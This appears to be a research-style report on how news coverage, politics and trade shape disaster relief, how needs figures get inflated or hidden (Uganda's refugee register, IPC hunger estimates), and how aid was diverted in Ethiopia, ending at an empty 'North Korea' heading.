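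Eisensee and Strömberg used two instruments for coverage to separate its effect from that of severity. The first was the 18 Olympic Games held in those years, which generated an average of 3.6 network news stories a day. The second was a broader measure called "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

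The Olympics don't make disasters less deadly, so if disasters during the Games get less news coverage and less relief, the lack of coverage is a likely reason. Eisensee and Strömberg found that neither the Olympics nor the amount of other news was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected, after accounting for country, type of disaster and time of year.

Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Dividing the second figure by the first to estimate the effect of coverage gives more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Using news pressure alone gives a more plausible 74 points. With both measures and controls for severity, the estimate is 68 points, give or take about 50. Coverage therefore seems to affect relief, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

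Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect of competing news in deaths. In their estimates, the chance of relief rises and falls with

*0.0442 × ln(deaths) − 0.0078 × news pressure*.

News pressure ranged from 4.42 minutes at the quietest time to 14.19 at the busiest. For a disaster at the busiest time to have the same chance of relief as one at the quietest, it must kill

*exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6*

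times as many people. A disaster during the Olympics needs about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

The first comparison uses the two extremes of a 35-year period. With a more ordinary difference of 2.4 minutes, or two standard deviations, the same formula implies that a disaster needs about 1.5 times as many deaths to have the same chance of receiving help.

The Olympics seem unlikely to have reduced relief by distracting officials rather than by crowding out news. Leaving out the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which caused political disputes, did not weaken the link between the Olympics and relief, and an ambassador living in a flooded country would probably notice the flood even during the Games. Missing data is a bigger weakness in the evidence. Only a little over half of the disasters in the sample had complete casualty figures, and among these the effect of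 coverage was significant only at the 10% level.

The 68-point estimate applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening but go uncovered when the news is busy. These also tend to be borderline cases for relief. The victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were certain to get American help, and most small landslides get none whether or not they are on television. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 points. Favouritism in American hurricane declarations was likewise greatest after storms of moderate strength.

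### Which disasters make the news

Bad luck with news coverage should even out between countries over time, but a lasting preference for certain disasters won't. American networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage needs nearly 39,000 times as many deaths as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage, and a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many as one in Europe. These ratios are so large partly because extra deaths raise the chance of coverage slowly, so even a moderate gap in coverage takes an enormous number of deaths to close.

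More recent data from other countries show a similar preference. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) matched 3,769 disasters since 2016 with articles from 466 news sources. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign reporting on the affected country rose by an average of 7.4%, while floods and droughts brought no reliable increase. However, three days is a short period for measuring coverage of droughts, which develop slowly.

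Social ties between countries also affect how much news coverage a disaster gets. Fetzer and Garg estimate that a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. They didn't study aid, but if donors respond to news coverage, they will tend to neglect countries with weaker social ties to their own, even when they have no strategic reason to.

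In interviews described by Nieman Lab, 30 senior officials from 16 donor governments said that sudden, intense coverage in their national media could increase aid whether or not the crisis merited it. One explained that Lebanon, as a middle-income country, would not normally have been included in a limited aid budget, but media interest in the 2020 Beirut port explosion helped change that.

The officials said news coverage affected only their fairly small emergency budgets. They plan the much larger annual budgets for long-running crises months ahead, which gives them time to prepare a defence of their choices. Some even gave more to crises the media ignored, because they expected other governments to neglect them. This might correct the bias, or overcorrect it if many donors do the same.

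### Friends, opponents and everyone in between

Evidence that donors favour allies is less consistent. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a formal alliance with the United States made no significant difference to a country's chance of receiving relief. But they compared each country with itself over time, so this result depends on countries whose alliance status changed, such as Iran, which stopped being an ally in 1979. Their method could not detect favouritism towards a country that was an ally throughout, so the result doesn't refute the claim that American disaster aid is political.

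Donors may also have reasons to help their opponents. In *Keeping Friends Close, But Enemies Closer*, Cheng and Minhas (2020) examined humanitarian aid, civil society aid and long-term development aid separately. They found that donors use natural disasters to gain influence over strategic opponents through humanitarian and civil society aid, but reserve development aid for their allies, whether or not there has been a disaster.

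This difference makes sense because a development project, such as a power station, requires years of cooperation with the recipient government. Sending a planeload of tents requires little cooperation and is easier to defend to voters who dislike that government.

How quickly donors commit aid also varies with their political closeness to the affected country. In *The Speed of Aid*, Fuchs and Siewers (2025) measured how many days 43 donor countries took to commit aid after 516 sudden emergencies, such as earthquakes and floods, between 2000 and 2022. They judged political closeness by how similarly countries voted at the UN General Assembly. Donors committed aid faster to the politically closest and most distant countries than to those in between.

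The response to the Haitian earthquake of January 2010 shows both motives. Haiti was one of the few countries that had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Taiwan's first rescue team arrived on 16 January. China refused to have relations with Haiti for that reason, but its rescue team arrived two days before Taiwan's.

If donors favour both friends and opponents, researchers can easily miss the influence of politics on aid. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to each ally and each opponent, and $5 million to each neutral country. A researcher who tests whether aid rises steadily with friendship will find no relationship, even though politics has doubled the aid to both allies and opponents.

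Fuchs and Siewers found that donors committed aid about nine days sooner to countries in the top quarter of their trading partners than to those in the bottom quarter, after accounting for the severity of the disaster and other factors. Donors also copied each other. On a typical day, a donor that had not yet acted had less than a 1% chance of doing so. Each other donor that had made its first commitment in the previous three days raised this chance by about 0.3 percentage points, or by up to 1.2 points if it sold the same kinds of exports to the affected country as the donor that had not yet acted.

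Several details suggest that this is commercial rivalry. The effect came from aid given directly to governments, which earns more gratitude from ministers than money given to charities. It appeared mostly after disasters of medium severity, and was almost absent among a group of donors known for giving mainly on humanitarian grounds.

Rivalry between donors has some benefit for victims, who get help sooner when two exporters compete to be generous. Victims in countries that buy little from any donor lose out.

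Some aid that looks strategic may also reflect sympathy. Countries that trade a lot with each other often have many of each other's migrants. Platte (2019), in *No calm after the storm*, found that the size and location of a country's diaspora are important predictors of the emergency aid it receives. Migrants can lobby for aid, but they also make a distant disaster feel closer to their neighbours and colleagues.

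### How large is the response?

Studies of the total amount of aid find less political influence. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* found that aid to a country rose by a median of 18% after a disaster. The median rise equalled 0.14% of national output and only about 3% of the damage. More severe disasters brought in more aid, while richer countries and those with larger foreign currency reserves received less, roughly as one would expect if donors cared about need. The study found no sign that political ties or strategic interests affected the size of the increase.

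This result doesn't rule out favouritism in smaller disasters, because the study covers only large ones, which donors find hard to ignore. Donors may also favour different recipients, so that their biases cancel out in the total.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. The same study reports that Yang (2008), using data on hurricane strength, found that aid eventually covered 73% of the damage in developing countries. David (2011) found no increase in aid after climatic disasters. These researchers used different methods and studied different disasters, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But moral hazard would be a much more serious worry if the 73% figure were right.

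In a newer IMF working paper, *Foreign Aid and (Big) Shocks*, Arezki, Camara and colleagues (2025) studied commitments by the 20 largest donors and China, and doubted that the money goes where the need is greatest. On average, a donor committed about 69% more to a country in a year with a natural disaster than in a year without one. The increase was greatest for countries in the second-richest quarter of recipients, at around 150%, compared with about 65% for the poorest. It was about 180% after fairly modest damage but only about 80% after the worst.

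These increases are percentages, however, and the poorest countries often receive a lot of aid already. For example, a poor country whose aid rose by 65% from $100 million would get another $65 million, while a richer country whose aid rose by 150% from $20 million would get only $30 million more. The findings show that aid doesn't rise in proportion to need, but not that poor countries receive less money after a disaster.

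The 69% figure also combines the decision to give aid with the decision about how much to give. Arezki and colleagues counted a year without any aid as a tiny positive amount, so a donor's first small grant to a country counts as an enormous percentage increase. That may be one reason their average is so much higher than the 18% median. They still found significant effects with methods that handle zeros better.

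In this version of the paper, countries that voted more often with the G7, a group of rich democracies, received more aid after disasters, as did countries with more capable governments. The revised version, *Natural Disasters and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2026), keeps the findings on poor and badly damaged countries but leaves out the test of voting, so the evidence on voting is tentative.

Commitments can also overstate how much aid arrives, and a minister can get most of the credit for generosity on the day of the announcement. Donors pledged $9.9 billion after the Haitian earthquake, then cancelled a sizeable share and paid out only half of the remaining commitments in the first two years. Across all disasters, Arezki and colleagues found no evidence that donors pay out commitments faster after a disaster than at other times.

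### What a Security Council seat is worth

The clearest evidence that donors buy influence comes from outside disaster relief. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to countries elected for two-year terms. Joining or leaving the council doesn't suddenly change how poor a country is, but its vote is much more valuable during its term.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59%, and UN aid by 8%, when the country joined the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events. Its timing closely matched the country's election to the council and departure from it, which is hard to explain by need.

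Temporary members of the UN Security Council also get better treatment from the IMF. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found in *Global Horse Trading* (2009) that they were more likely to have IMF programmes, and in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) that their programmes had about 30% fewer conditions. The IMF's largest shareholders presumably approve easier terms for countries whose votes they want.

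Most of the American aid that rose when countries sat on the UN Security Council was not for emergencies, and funding for an existing road project is easier to trade for a vote than help after an unexpected earthquake. But crisis loans from the IMF are emergency assistance, and they are far larger than most disaster relief.

### Who decides in Washington now

Most research on American disaster aid describes a system that no longer exists. The United States used to provide 43% of the world's public humanitarian funding, according to the think tank CSIS, and USAID ran most of its disaster response. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and by July the humanitarian staff had shrunk from more than 1,000 people to about 50, who worked inside the State Department's refugee bureau.

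The State Department's refugee bureau took over disaster response from USAID on 16 May 2025, according to Devex's *State Department refugee office assumes USAID’s disaster response role*. An internal cable said that the goals of American assistance would "remain the same" and that it would follow foreign policy priorities "under the America First agenda". Reuters' *State Department refugee office to assume USAID's disaster aid role, says cable* reported that embassies now had to consult the bureau about declaring a disaster and needed its approval to spend up to $100,000 on the initial response.

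In March 2026 the State Department moved the work again, to a new Bureau of Disaster and Humanitarian Response. The bureau has about 200 staff in Washington and will run operations through 12 regional hubs, according to AP's *US to set up 12 regional disaster response hubs* (2026). Devex's *State Dept Bureau of Disaster and Humanitarian Response* (2026) reports a budget of $5.4 billion. The Secretary of State has delegated his authority over international disaster aid to the assistant secretary in charge (PRIA, *State Sec Delegates Disaster Response Authority for Swift Action*, 2026).

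Diplomacy influenced American relief long before these changes. Under the old rules, officials could declare a disaster only if helping was in the US government's interest, and ambassadors made most of the declarations. According to *US State Department proposes humanitarian overhaul* (Igoe and Miolene, 2026), one aim of the new bureau is to separate disaster relief from politically charged migration programmes. That could make relief somewhat less political than it was under the refugee bureau.

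The officials who allocate US relief now work for the State Department, whose main job is to win cooperation from other governments. USAID's humanitarian staff could at least argue for a flooded country that had nothing to offer the United States. In domestic relief, damage assessments were much less biased when a career civil servant oversaw them, so it probably matters whether career civil servants fill the new posts.

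The cuts may matter as much as the reorganisation. With less money and fewer experts, the United States will have to refuse aid for some disasters that it would once have routinely helped with. More cases will then be borderline, and news coverage and politics have had the most influence in such cases.

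## Do governments and agencies exaggerate emergencies, or hide them?

The largest study of official hunger estimates found that they are too low, and poor governments usually don't ask for help at all. Governments and aid agencies do have a reason to exaggerate, because donors decide what to give based on how bad an emergency is, and most of that information comes from those who will receive the money.

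### From people affected to money requested

A UN appeal starts with a needs assessment, for which OCHA's *Glossary* defines three groups of people, each of which is part of the one before:

1. People affected are all those whose lives or livelihoods the crisis has directly touched.
2. People in need are those whose safety, rights or living conditions are threatened or disrupted, and who can't get back to normal in time without extra help.
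3. People targeted are those whom the agencies plan to help.

The target is smaller than the need because agencies can't help everyone or reach every area, and because national governments and others help some people themselves. Agencies usually set the target once they have some idea of how much money is coming, so it partly reflects how much they expect donors to give.

Agencies price the plan either by adding up the costs of their projects or by multiplying the number of people by an average cost. The UN estimates that 234 million people now need emergency assistance and aims to help 148 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The $37 billion appeal comes to $250 for each person targeted. The 2026 appeal sought $33 billion for 135 million people, or $244 each. The larger target accounts for about $3.2 billion of the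 $4 billion increase, and the higher cost per person accounts for the rest.

Judgment enters mostly at the second step. UN guidance in JIAF's *Data Scenario Identification for PiN* describes need as a concept "without widely agreed boundaries". Another guide, *Humanitarian Population Figures* (2016), reported that agencies calculated need in many different ways and explained so little that nobody could reproduce the results.

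The UN and its partners have since adopted a common method, the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF). Specialists in food, water, shelter and other fields each estimate how many people need their kind of help in each area. According to slides from JIAF (2023), the overall figure combines the highest estimate that partners have validated in each area. Here is an invented example:

| | Need food | Need clean water | Counted as in need |
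|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| District B | 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 55,000 | 65,000 |

This method avoids counting a family twice when it lacks both food and clean water. But if the hungry people and the people without clean water in District A are different people, 70,000 need help there and the method misses 30,000 of them.

The method can also produce figures that are too high. If the water specialists add 10,000 people to their estimate for District B, the total rises by 10,000. Even honest errors tend to raise the total, because the highest of several rough estimates is more likely to be too high than too low.

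Partners are supposed to catch such errors by discussing odd-looking figures in joint meetings. The Humanitarian Programme Cycle Steering Group's *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023) says that no statistical model can yet do this reliably, so the framework relies on expert judgment and consensus as well as data.

### Who gains from a high figure?

A government that receives more aid can spend its own money on something else. Agencies need money to keep their staff and programmes. Local officials get more supplies to hand out to their supporters, or to steal after delivery, and a refugee who registers twice may get two rations.

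Others prefer a low figure. Donors can give less without looking mean, and a government can avoid blame for letting a crisis develop.

Donors' reluctance to pay may encourage exaggeration. The 2026 appeal is 45% funded, and an agency that expects 45 cents for every dollar it requests has a reason to ask for more than twice what it needs. Donors who suspect this will discount every claim, so an honest agency will get too little. If the donors' total budget is fixed, any extra money an agency gets by exaggerating leaves less for people in other emergencies.

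Agencies can also make their results look better than they are. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that they reached 95 million people in 2026. That figure includes anyone who received some form of assistance, so a family that got one blanket counts the same as a family that got food all year.

### Uganda's missing refugees

On 1 March 2018 Uganda's register listed 1,444,856 refugees and asylum seekers. The prime minister's office, which handles registration, then ordered officials to check everyone's identity with improved biometric tools, such as fingerprinting. They found only 1,092,213 of the people listed, according to a joint statement by the government and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2018). Another 62,139 people had arrived since, which brought the total to 1,154,352.

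Ampurire (2018), in *OPM Scandal*, linked the findings to a scandal in the prime minister's office. The preliminary figures show how little of the gap officials could firmly attribute to false registration:

| What officials learned about the missing people | Number | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives didn't know where they were | 158,533 | 45% |
| Nothing | 97,153 | 28% |
| Relatives said they had gone home | 34,174 | 10% |
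| They had registered more than once | 9,481 | 3% |
| They had died | 3,931 | 1% |
| They were Ugandan citizens | 1,489 | 0.4% |
| Other closed records | 47,882 | 14% |

The statement doesn't explain the last group, though it mentions a separate recount of refugees in cities.

Duplicate registrations and Ugandan citizens made up less than 1% of the original register. Entries for refugees who had since died or left are a different problem, because they were accurate when officials made them. Nobody knows what happened to the people in the first two rows. Some had probably gone home, since about 80,000 refugees may have returned to South Sudan in the preceding months. Others may never have existed. If nobody in those two rows existed, false and duplicate entries made up about 18% of the register.

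There is some evidence of cheating. Children aged 3 to 12 made up 40% of the people whom relatives reported absent. Uganda didn't fingerprint children under five, so a family could register the same child more than once, and staff saw families do this during the check. Staff also turned away about 35,000 people who had already been verified elsewhere or were impersonating someone.

But most of the absentees were South Sudanese who had arrived in 2016 and 2017, when as many as 8,000 people a day crossed the border and overwhelmed the registration system. The new count could also be too low. Refugees in cities receive no humanitarian aid, so some may not have bothered to come.

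Checks like this usually reduce the number of registered refugees, according to a separate UNHCR (2018) announcement. A drop is likely even without fraud. Registers gradually become too large because refugees have good reason to register when they arrive but little reason to report leaving.

Aid for Uganda's refugees fell short even after allowing for the inflated register. A joint statement by aid groups including Oxfam and Save the Children, *Verification exercise confirms Uganda hosts Africa's largest refugee population* (2018), reported that donors had provided only 42% of the money requested for that year. If the request had been cut by 24%, to match the fall in the register, the same money would have covered only 55% of it.

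### Are hunger figures too high?

The main international system for measuring hunger is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. In each country, analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions review surveys, food prices and other evidence, and agree on the figures in private. If at least 20% of an area's people are in phase 3 or worse, the IPC classifies the area as in crisis, which signals that it needs urgent help. Its figures guide about $6 billion of food aid a year.

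Many people who use these figures think they are inflated. In interviews with more than 20 humanitarian officials and analysts, one donor said the analysts had an incentive to exaggerate to attract money. A former member of one of the groups thought it probably did overestimate the number of hungry people.

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) tested whether analysts exaggerate hunger to attract aid, using nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. If they did, an unusual number of assessments should have put the share of acutely hungry people at or just above 20%. Instead, the results clustered just below 20%. The paper also compared official figures with the underlying household surveys, where available. Based on the average of several hunger indicators, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) had missed about one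 in five acutely hungry people.

The one-in-five estimate is less certain than the clustering of areas just below 20%. Nobody can observe hunger directly, and the indicators often disagree. Families who hope for aid may also exaggerate their hunger to interviewers, in which case analysts who lower the results are correcting an error. But such corrections wouldn't explain the clustering. Analysts seem to choose the lower classification when they are unsure, perhaps because they fear that a false alarm would confirm donors' suspicions.

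The IPC itself asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara. Hope Michelson, the study's lead author, said warnings about hunger are hard to judge because "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". A warning that brings in enough food to prevent a crisis will look like an exaggeration afterwards.

### What it costs to check

Uganda's check took eight months, with more than 400 staff at over 68 sites. Biometric registration is good at finding people who have registered twice, but it doesn't show whether someone needs help. It can also exclude people who are too ill to travel or who miss the deadline, which is why Uganda allowed two extra months. A database of refugees' fingerprints would also be dangerous if the government they had fled obtained it.

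Household surveys are quicker because they need only a sample of people, and they reveal more about hunger than fingerprinting does. But interviewers often can't enter the most dangerous areas, where need may be greatest.

Satellite images can show flooded houses or new tents within days, without the government's permission. Clouds can delay the images, and images can't show whether the people in the tents have eaten. Detailed images of a camp could also help an armed group attack it.

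Analysts can also compare the IPC's figures with those from FEWS NET (2026), a famine warning service funded by the US government, which uses a different method to estimate how many people need food aid. A large disagreement between the two is a reason to look more closely. But this check depends on one donor. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that FEWS NET was offline from January to June 2025 after the United States paused foreign aid.

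Joint analysis under the JIAF requires only four to six days of meetings, on top of each group's own research, and it forces agencies to defend their figures to others who want the same money. However, the UN publishes its global overview just once a year, so the results can soon be out of date.

The slower checks are little use in the first week after an earthquake. Donors could send the first supplies based on a rough estimate, then demand better evidence before paying for months of further help.

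### How the cuts of 2025 changed the count

At the start of 2025 the UN counted about 300 million people in need and aimed to help 181 million, according to ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025), a briefing from a network that studies humanitarian aid. The UN then lowered its target because the United States and other donors had cut their funding. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Millions in Need Will Not Get Aid Unless Global Solidarity Revived* (2025) reports that the UN's "hyper-prioritised" appeal in June sought $29 billion for 114 million people. The UN's aid chief, Tom Fletcher, said the original appeal "remains fully valid and should be fully funded", according to OCHA.

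The number of people in need also fell for 2026, to 239 million. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) says this reflects "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering". About 50 million of the people in need in 2025 were counted under plans that the UN has since ended or left out, which could explain most of the fall. Some of those plans were temporary responses to storms and droughts. But the UN also dropped regional plans for refugees from Afghanistan, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose needs had not ended, though country plans may still include some of these refugees. ALNAP found the basis for the new method unclear.

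Tighter definitions had already cut the number of people counted as in need by 25% between the 2023 and 2025 plans. The recent decline is therefore weak evidence that need has fallen or that earlier figures were inflated.

The cuts have also reduced data collection. The World Food Programme interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. Of 65 countries and territories in a global report on food crises, 18 had no usable data on acute hunger. ALNAP warns of a vicious circle in which agencies leave areas that are no longer a priority, and people there go uncounted when conditions get worse. The lack of data may then make the decision to leave seem justified.

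### Why governments hide emergencies

The missing hunger data is partly due to a lack of money, but the World Bank notes that restrictions on collecting or sharing data also contributed. In 1985 Sudan had a famine of similar size to the notorious one in Ethiopia, but its government said conditions were normal. It feared that an emergency would expose the failure of its farming policies, and it asked for help only when it could no longer deny the famine.

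*No relief* (Grossman, 2024) describes this case and argues that such behaviour follows a pattern. Donors regard a flood as bad luck, so a government can ask for help without embarrassment, but a drought develops slowly, so asking for help means admitting that it failed to act in time. Leaders want to seem competent because donors give trusted governments more development aid, which lasts for years and often passes through the state, whereas humanitarian aid usually lasts a few months and goes mostly through charities.

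Grossman studied 319 floods and 245 droughts in lower- and lower-middle-income countries from 1989 to 2019. Each affected at least 1% of the country's population. Governments asked for humanitarian aid after only 27% of these disasters.

The raw difference is small, with requests after 28% of floods and 25% of droughts. But when Grossman compared floods and droughts within the same country and accounted for the year, a request was 12 percentage points more likely after a flood. The gap rose to 15 points after controlling for factors such as national income, conflict and the share of people affected. The average drought affected 16% of the population, compared with 5% for the average flood, so need alone should have led to more requests after droughts.

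Grossman takes her list of disasters from EM-DAT. Sixteen of the droughts, but only one of the floods, seem to have entered that database solely because of a declaration or an appeal. This should make requests look more common after droughts, so it can't explain her result. A drought that a government successfully hid may not be in the database.

Other explanations are possible, though. Floods look more dramatic on television than droughts, which may put more pressure on leaders to act. A country that receives food aid every year may not need to make a new request when the rains fail. Grossman also couldn't tell whether the victims supported the government or its opponents.

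Her other evidence gives the theory some support. In a survey of officials in Niger, 80% wanted donors to increase development aid rather than humanitarian aid. Governments that stayed silent also risked missing out on aid, because the United States was 18 percentage points more likely to offer it when a government had asked.

She also looked at ratings of how risky countries are for investors, on a scale where 100 is safest. When a government both declared an emergency and requested aid over a drought, its economic rating was almost 7 points lower the following month. There was no such fall after floods. But requests without a declaration had no significant effect on the ratings, which fits poorly with a theory that asking for aid is shameful.

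Pride can also discourage requests. India refused all foreign aid after the 2004 tsunami and said it could cope alone. Carnegie and Dolan (2020) argue that states refuse help they need because they want to look self-sufficient. Grossman thinks this works only for countries that, unlike Niger, could plausibly manage alone. Burma's rulers also refused aid at first after a cyclone in 2008, but they seem to have been more worried about foreign interference.

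### When to expect each error

Exaggeration is most likely when aid depends on a headcount that outsiders can't easily check and nobody will blame the people who report it, such as the number of people left homeless by a sudden flood. Old registers are also likely to list too many people, even if everyone who compiled them was honest.

Governments are more likely to understate an emergency if it developed slowly or exposes their own mistakes. A government whose regulators had overlooked a dangerous AI system would have a similar reason to report it late. Estimates of how many people need help may also be too low if analysts fear raising a false alarm or agencies have too little money to look for them.

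Exaggeration and concealment can occur in the same emergency. A district official may inflate a list of hungry families while ministers in the capital deny that there is a famine. A government may also switch from hiding a crisis to exaggerating it. Once its denials have failed, it has less reputation to protect and can still gain from more aid, so donors should be wary of high figures from a government that has just admitted to a crisis.

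## How do recipient governments divert emergency aid?

A government can report an emergency accurately and still take some of the aid. Diversion means taking aid from the people donors meant it for, or redirecting it to others. Rebels, traders and aid workers do it too, but governments have the most opportunities because they control the ports, the roads and often the list of people who get food.

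### How aid goes missing

Officials who write the list of people to receive food aid can leave out villages that support the opposition, or add people who don't exist and keep their rations. They can also sell the food or give it to soldiers once it is in a government warehouse or on an army truck.

A government can also profit from aid without taking any of the food. Suppose an aid agency brings in $10 million to buy local grain and must by law exchange the money at the central bank for 50 shillings to the dollar, when traders would pay 100. The agency gets half as many shillings as it would on the open market, and the central bank keeps the difference. Governments can also take aid money through import taxes and compulsory fees for government trucks.

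Governments can keep aid from people without stealing it, by denying access. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the destruction of several bridges in June 2021 virtually halted supplies, according to *The international humanitarian response to famine in Tigray, Ethiopia*, and the head of the World Health Organization called the situation a blockade. The federal government blamed Tigrayan fighters for the lack of access. According to VoxEU's *Humanitarian aid and political motives*, Burma's rulers at first refused aid after the 2008 cyclone and were also accused of steering some of it to their own ethnic group.

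The hardest kind of diversion to detect can occur even when all the food aid reaches hungry families. Suppose a government plans to import 300,000 tonnes of grain for its poor at $300 a tonne. Donors send 200,000 tonnes, so the government cuts its own order by 150,000. The poor get only 50,000 tonnes more than they would have without the aid. The government saves $45 million that it can spend on something else, so three-quarters of the aid has in effect gone to the treasury.

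Inspectors who track the donated grain will find nothing wrong. To detect the diversion, they would have to estimate how much grain the government would have bought without aid. A government that couldn't have afforded any grain can't divert aid this way, and one that spends the saved $45 million on clinics may do no harm. But if the donor wanted to feed more people, most of its money has in effect paid for something else.

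### Ethiopia in 2023

The war in Tigray ended in November 2022, and American aid officials resumed regular visits there the following February. In March they found evidence of widespread diversion, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025). The food stolen in one town would have fed 134,000 people for a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Once starved by war, millions of Ethiopians go hungry again* (2023) reports that food still marked with the US flag was on sale in markets and stacked at commercial flour mills.

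USAID suspended food aid to Tigray on 3 May. It suspended food aid to all of Ethiopia on 7 June, after finding diversion in six of the country's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities. The World Food Programme (WFP) also stopped deliveries to Tigray in May and to the rest of the country in June. Its school meals and nutrition programmes for young children and pregnant women continued, according to UN News' *UN suspends food assistance as Ethiopia wrestles with aid diversions*.

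In a leaked memo, a group of donors blamed federal and regional government bodies for orchestrating the diversion of food aid in Ethiopia. Addis Standard's *Donor-funded food diversion in Ethiopia 'coordinated, criminal scheme'* reports that American monitors had visited 63 flour mills and that, according to the memo, military units across the country were benefiting. Tigray's own investigation also implicated regional and federal officials, as well as soldiers from neighbouring Eritrea, according to Reuters' *Many culprits stole food aid in north Ethiopia, investigation finds* (2023). By September, Tigray's leader had announced 480 arrests. The federal government dismissed as "propaganda" the claim that it was mainly responsible, but agreed to a joint investigation with the United States.

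According to a WFP audit (2025), the agency's investigators later examined three regions and found no evidence that its employees or partner organisations ran a large scheme to divert food before distribution. Cases in which local authorities appear responsible fall outside the investigators' mandate, so this finding doesn't clear the government.

The audit shows that food on a market stall is weak evidence of theft, because many families sell part of their ration to pay for soap, clean water or transport. They still did so after the reforms. Large stocks at dozens of flour mills are harder to explain by such sales, though a trader could have bought grain from hundreds of families.

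Tigray's investigators traced about 7,000 tonnes of stolen wheat, enough to feed about 470,000 people for a month at 15 kg each, a common monthly ration in Ethiopia. In Tigray, 5.4 million people relied on aid. The total loss is unknown but was probably larger, since the investigators counted only what they could trace in one region.

### Why nobody noticed

Before the suspension, WFP didn't control who received its food. Regional governments told it how many people needed rations in each district, and it delivered the food to local authorities. In many places community leaders then collected the rations and shared them out by their own criteria.

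In 2021, USAID decided to expand aid to Ethiopia even though it couldn't monitor the aid properly, an approach it called "no regrets". This can be the right choice when famine threatens, because if officials steal 30% of the food, the other 70% still feeds people.

USAID's low spending on checking is harder to defend. Three officials oversaw 15 food grants worth $1.4 billion, and one of them managed ten of these plus 30 grants for other kinds of aid. Staff relied mainly on video meetings every two weeks with the organisations that delivered the food, although they had little trust in those organisations' data. They never seriously considered hiring independent monitors, partly because hiring them could take over two years and the war might have ended by then. When USAID finally wanted monitors, in July 2023, it joined a contract that its Ethiopian mission already had.

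### The price of reform

USAID resumed food aid to refugees in Ethiopia in October 2023 after moving some duties away from the government (Igoe, 2023, *USAID resumes food aid to refugees in Ethiopia after theft scandal*). On 14 November the agency announced that it would resume food aid across the country for a one-year trial. The national suspension had lasted more than five months, and Tigray's more than six.

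WFP now registers households digitally, tracks its trucks by GPS and pays charities rather than local authorities to hand out general food rations. In the first phase it registered 1.7 million households. Communities help choose who qualifies, and WFP repeats the selection if more than 15% of the choices are wrong.

WFP estimated in June 2024 that these reforms had raised its costs by $88.9 million, of which about $63 million was the recurring cost of using charities instead of regional governments. It spent $420 million in Ethiopia in 2024. If the $63 million is an annual figure, the new system has to prevent the loss of roughly 15% of the aid to pay for itself. The system may be worth more to WFP than the aid it saves, because donors might not have resumed funding without it.

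The government still supplies the main data on which areas need food and takes the lead in choosing them. The reforms also did not cover school meals and nutrition programmes, which reached about 40% of the people WFP helped in 2024. Sending food through charities does not guarantee against theft either, since some of the food diverted in 2023 had gone through Catholic Relief Services, an American charity.

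### What the suspension cost

Researchers from Mekele University and the local health authorities attributed 1,329 deaths in Tigray to hunger, based on a household census in August 2023. They counted deaths from the ceasefire in November 2022, according to the Associated Press' *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray region* (2023), so some people died months before the aid suspension, although DW describes these as deaths following the aid cuts. The census covered only nine of Tigray's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps for displaced people, so the regional total was almost certainly much higher.

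Deaths from all causes in the areas studied, a more useful figure, rose from 159 in March to 305 in July. The rise is consistent with the suspension causing deaths, but people remember recent deaths better than older ones, which would exaggerate the increase. Hunger was also severe before the food stopped. MSF, a medical charity, said malnutrition among its patients was already well above the emergency threshold.

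The suspension very likely killed people, though. None of Tigray's 6 million people received food aid in May, according to a UN memo. But nobody has compared Tigray with a similar region where food aid continued, so it is impossible to say how many of the deaths the suspension caused.

### An older dispute

Evidence from Ethiopia's famine of 1984 and 1985 is even more contested. The military government blocked aid to rebel-held areas. It also moved about 600,000 people from the north to the south, many by force, and expelled MSF's French section after it criticised the programme. The government said it was moving people off exhausted land, while critics said it used food to lure them into transit camps and wanted to deprive the rebels of support.

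Tigrayan rebels were also accused of diverting aid. In a 2010 BBC programme, one of their former leaders said they had spent 95% of about $100 million in aid on weapons and on building their movement. Another former rebel said he had posed as a grain merchant and sold an aid worker sacks that were partly full of sand. The aid worker didn't believe this, and Meles Zenawi, a rebel leader who had become prime minister, denied the claims. The BBC later apologised for giving the impression that money from Bob Geldof's Band Aid had bought weapons.

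Some diversion seems likely, since the CIA concluded in 1985 that rebels were almost certainly using some relief money for military purposes. The 95% figure is much less certain because it came from men who had fallen out with Meles.

### North Korea

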